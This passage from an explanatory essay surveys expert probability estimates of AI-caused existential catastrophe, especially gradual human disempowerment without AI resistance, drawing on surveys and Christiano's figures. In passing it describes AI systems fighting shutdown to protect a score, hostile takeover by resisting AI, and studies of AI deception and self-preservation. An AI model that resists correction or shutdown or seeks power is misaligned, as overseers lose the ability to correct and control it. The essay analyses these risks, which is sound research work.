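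He also expected the obedient phase before a takeover to be short. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He conceded that Part I of his essay was misleading on this point, especially its last sentence, about humanity's future spread through the stars. If he is right, the four routes matter mainly because they use up time in which people could still prevent a takeover, and their effect would appear in estimates of takeover risk.

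### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020 Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Each respondent assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and gave probabilities for which scenario was responsible, choosing among five named scenarios and "other scenarios".

| Scenario | What it involves | Average probability |
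|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems later fail catastrophically | 16% |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue measurable goals instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | 18% |
| War and misuse | People cause the catastrophe, with AI as a weapon or an aggravating factor | 26% for the two together |
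| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The medians were lower than the averages, at between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 per cent for the rest. They add up to no more than 82.5 per cent, although the scenarios were meant to cover every case. Most respondents thought some scenarios unlikely and a few gave those scenarios very high probabilities, which raises an average but hardly affects a median. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more.

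These probabilities assume that an existential catastrophe from AI occurs, so the overall risk is each probability multiplied by the chance of such a catastrophe. For someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent, the overall risk is 1 to 1.25 per cent using the medians, and 1.8 per cent using the average for easy-to-measure goals.

The respondents' own median estimate for an AI catastrophe was also roughly 10 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the survey's unpublished full paper. Individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent, and multiplying them by the same 18 per cent gives a range of about 0.02 to 18 per cent. Respondents also had little confidence in how they had divided the probability, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

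The option about easy-to-measure goals is a poor match for failures without resistance, for three reasons.

1. It required people to lose only "some influence over the future". A respondent could have been thinking of a world in which people had lost influence over one part of life and kept the rest, although the survey as a whole assumed an existential catastrophe.
2. It excluded cases in which the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurred. If flawed proxies weakened a society and a resisting AI then took it over, the respondent would have counted the whole catastrophe under the other scenario.
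3. It did not rule out resistance. An AI system that pursues an easy-to-measure goal might fight a shutdown because a shutdown would lower its score, as in the last of Clarke's five mechanisms for lock-in.

The exclusion biases the figure downward as a measure of these failures, and the lack of any rule about resistance biases it upward. Some relevant cases may also be under other headings. For example, a dictator who uses obedient AI to keep power would probably count as misuse. The published results don't show whether these errors cancel out.

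The respondents' own fields may have affected their answers too. Astral Codex Ten reports that people in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and people in technical work about technical failures. The difference seems to have been roughly 10 per cent versus 15 per cent.

### Christiano's estimates in 2023

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The second figure includes the first.

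| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | Does it require resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that people built take over | 15% | Not by his definition |
| AI systems that earlier AI built take over | 7% | Not by his definition |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | No |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | No |
| Total | 46% | |

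Of the 24 points between the two figures, 9 are for mass death without a takeover and 15 are for other irreversible mistakes. His examples of such mistakes are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. The 15 points could include a permanent failure through hidden harm or dependence, but they could also include a treaty that unwisely divided up space for ever, which need not involve a faulty AI system.

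Some failures without resistance could also fall within the 22 per cent. Christiano defines a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have been unable to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. He describes this as humanity giving up control, which a society could do by gradually handing its decisions to systems that would have accepted an order to stop. His figures therefore don't show whether these failures account for most of the 46 per cent or almost none of it.

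Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He said he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, and that only the 15 per cent for takeover by systems people had built was really related to his work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still repeats his total without its parts, listing "Paul Christiano: 46%" next to a survey result about extinction, although it cautions that people define "doom" differently. Christiano's estimate that most people will die within ten years of powerful AI was 20 per cent, less than half the listed figure.

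### What later estimates count

Later surveys had more respondents, but none of those below isolates failures that involve no resistance from the AI. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question at Harvard, gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the average as 16.2 per cent. The question combines two very different outcomes and doesn't cover how either would come about.

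Extinction through the four routes can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, so estimates of the latter set an upper limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI responsible for about 3 points. If that forecast is right, the chance of extinction through the four routes would be no more than about 3 per cent. The paper also presents the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10 per cent for AI as a chance of extinction. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes people could survive, so his figure doesn't set the same limit.

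Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to separating causes. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush out unsafe systems to stay ahead. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent (uncertainty range 12.0 to 21.6) if nobody took extra precautions. With practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. This suggests that the experts thought harm from competition was at least partly correctable.

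Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe any event that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Humanity could recover from many such events. The experts gave at least 18 of the 24 risks a 10 per cent or greater chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without extra precautions. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent. But the risks clearly overlap, since a race between companies can produce the dangerous capabilities that criminals then misuse. The figures therefore can't be added together, and no single figure can be treated as the share of risk from a separate route to catastrophe.

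In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The question counts only deaths, so it excludes outcomes in which everyone survives but has no influence. Outcomes in which most people live make up more than half of Christiano's 46 per cent.

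The panel's estimates also depend heavily on what people count as caused by AI. The median expert attributed 67 per cent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers outside AI were substantial in their own right. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity because hospitals could not work without a failed AI system, the first group would probably attribute the deaths to AI and the second to the virus.

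Two of the panel's other questions are closer to failures without resistance. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. The median expert also gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, with rapid progress, at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Errors in infrastructure require no resistance from the AI, and a loss of democracy would reduce most citizens' influence. But people could recover from either, and neither forecast estimates how often the damage would last.

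Research on how AI systems behave hasn't filled this gap. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. They left out passive loss of control, and concentrated on AI that seeks power because they consider a system that resists correction much harder to recover from. That comparison holds when people are trying to regain control, which they aren't in most of the failures described here. There are no good probability estimates for failures involving resistance either, so nobody can calculate what share of the total risk the four routes carry.

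Researchers who argue about gradual disempowerment have mostly discussed how it would happen, not how likely it is. Jedlička calls the forecasts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues "rather unlikely", on the grounds that they leave out people's opposition. This criticism is about missing steps in an argument, so it doesn't justify assigning a percentage.

### What makes an answer high or low

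Most of the disagreement is probably about permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the path to permanent disempowerment into stages: AI acquires authority over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose any realistic way to regain it. The table gives invented probabilities that two people might assign to each stage, assuming the earlier stages have happened.

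| Stage | Worried person | Unworried person |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes most important decisions | 90% | 50% |
| People then lose meaningful influence | 70% | 20% |
| They never regain it | 30% | 2% |
| All of these happen | 19% | 0.2% |

The final answers differ by a factor of almost 100. Disagreement about whether people could recover contributes a factor of 15, while disagreement about how widely people will use AI contributes less than a factor of two. The surveys of reviewers, doctors and programmers described earlier provide evidence mostly about the first two stages and little about recovery over generations, so more of it would leave most of the gap in place.

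A person's estimate of this risk also depends on how likely they think a hostile takeover by a resisting AI is, because a takeover would leave no time for slower failures. Suppose two people agree that, if no such takeover happens first, there is a 20 per cent chance of permanent loss through the four routes. One puts the probability of a takeover at 80 per cent, which reduces the overall chance of loss through the four routes to 4 per cent. The other puts it at 10 per cent and gets 18 per cent. The second person's total risk is 28 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the first, but almost two-thirds of it comes from failures without resistance.

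Christiano thought he and Shulman differed in this way. He expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe in most cases, so he considered the most realistic failures to be near misses, in which people had already prevented the obvious disasters. Someone who expects things to go badly will find total and sudden failures more realistic. A high estimate for the four routes can therefore reflect optimism about the rest of AI safety.

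People also differ over whether society corrects itself. In 2023 Christiano considered the world fairly well protected from extinction, but he saw no wider process that would correct a takeover or other lasting failure. A commenter who put the chance of takeover at 24 per cent, close to Christiano's estimate, was more sceptical of catastrophe without one, thinking the world so robust that derailing it would take active effort. Horizon and Robodebt support the commenter to some extent, since people eventually stopped both, but in each case the victims knew that something was wrong.

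Rapid progress leaves less time to correct failures. The institute's forecasters broadly agreed that it also raises the risk, because policy and society have less time to adapt. Some doubted, though, that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. That reasoning fits visible harms, but a flawed proxy that keeps improving would give no such warning.

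Some of the variation in estimates comes from how people define disempowerment, so two people with identical expectations could give very different answers. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting about existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. One of them did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like those alive today existed. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

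The form of the question can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2023 that when it asked people for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording of AI Impacts' survey of researchers exaggerated the danger. The share of those researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how AI Impacts asked.

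Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before the Harvard event, the audience's median estimate was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend, and their question was worded slightly differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

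Researchers could get a better estimate, though still a guess, by asking forecasters about these failures specifically. They could tell forecasters to assume that no AI system ever acts to prevent its own correction, then ask separately about extinction and permanent loss of influence. To estimate the indirect effect, they could ask for the risk of war, misuse and hostile takeover twice, first assuming that people can still correct the AI systems they rely on, then assuming that they can't. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel to compare slow with rapid progress in this way.
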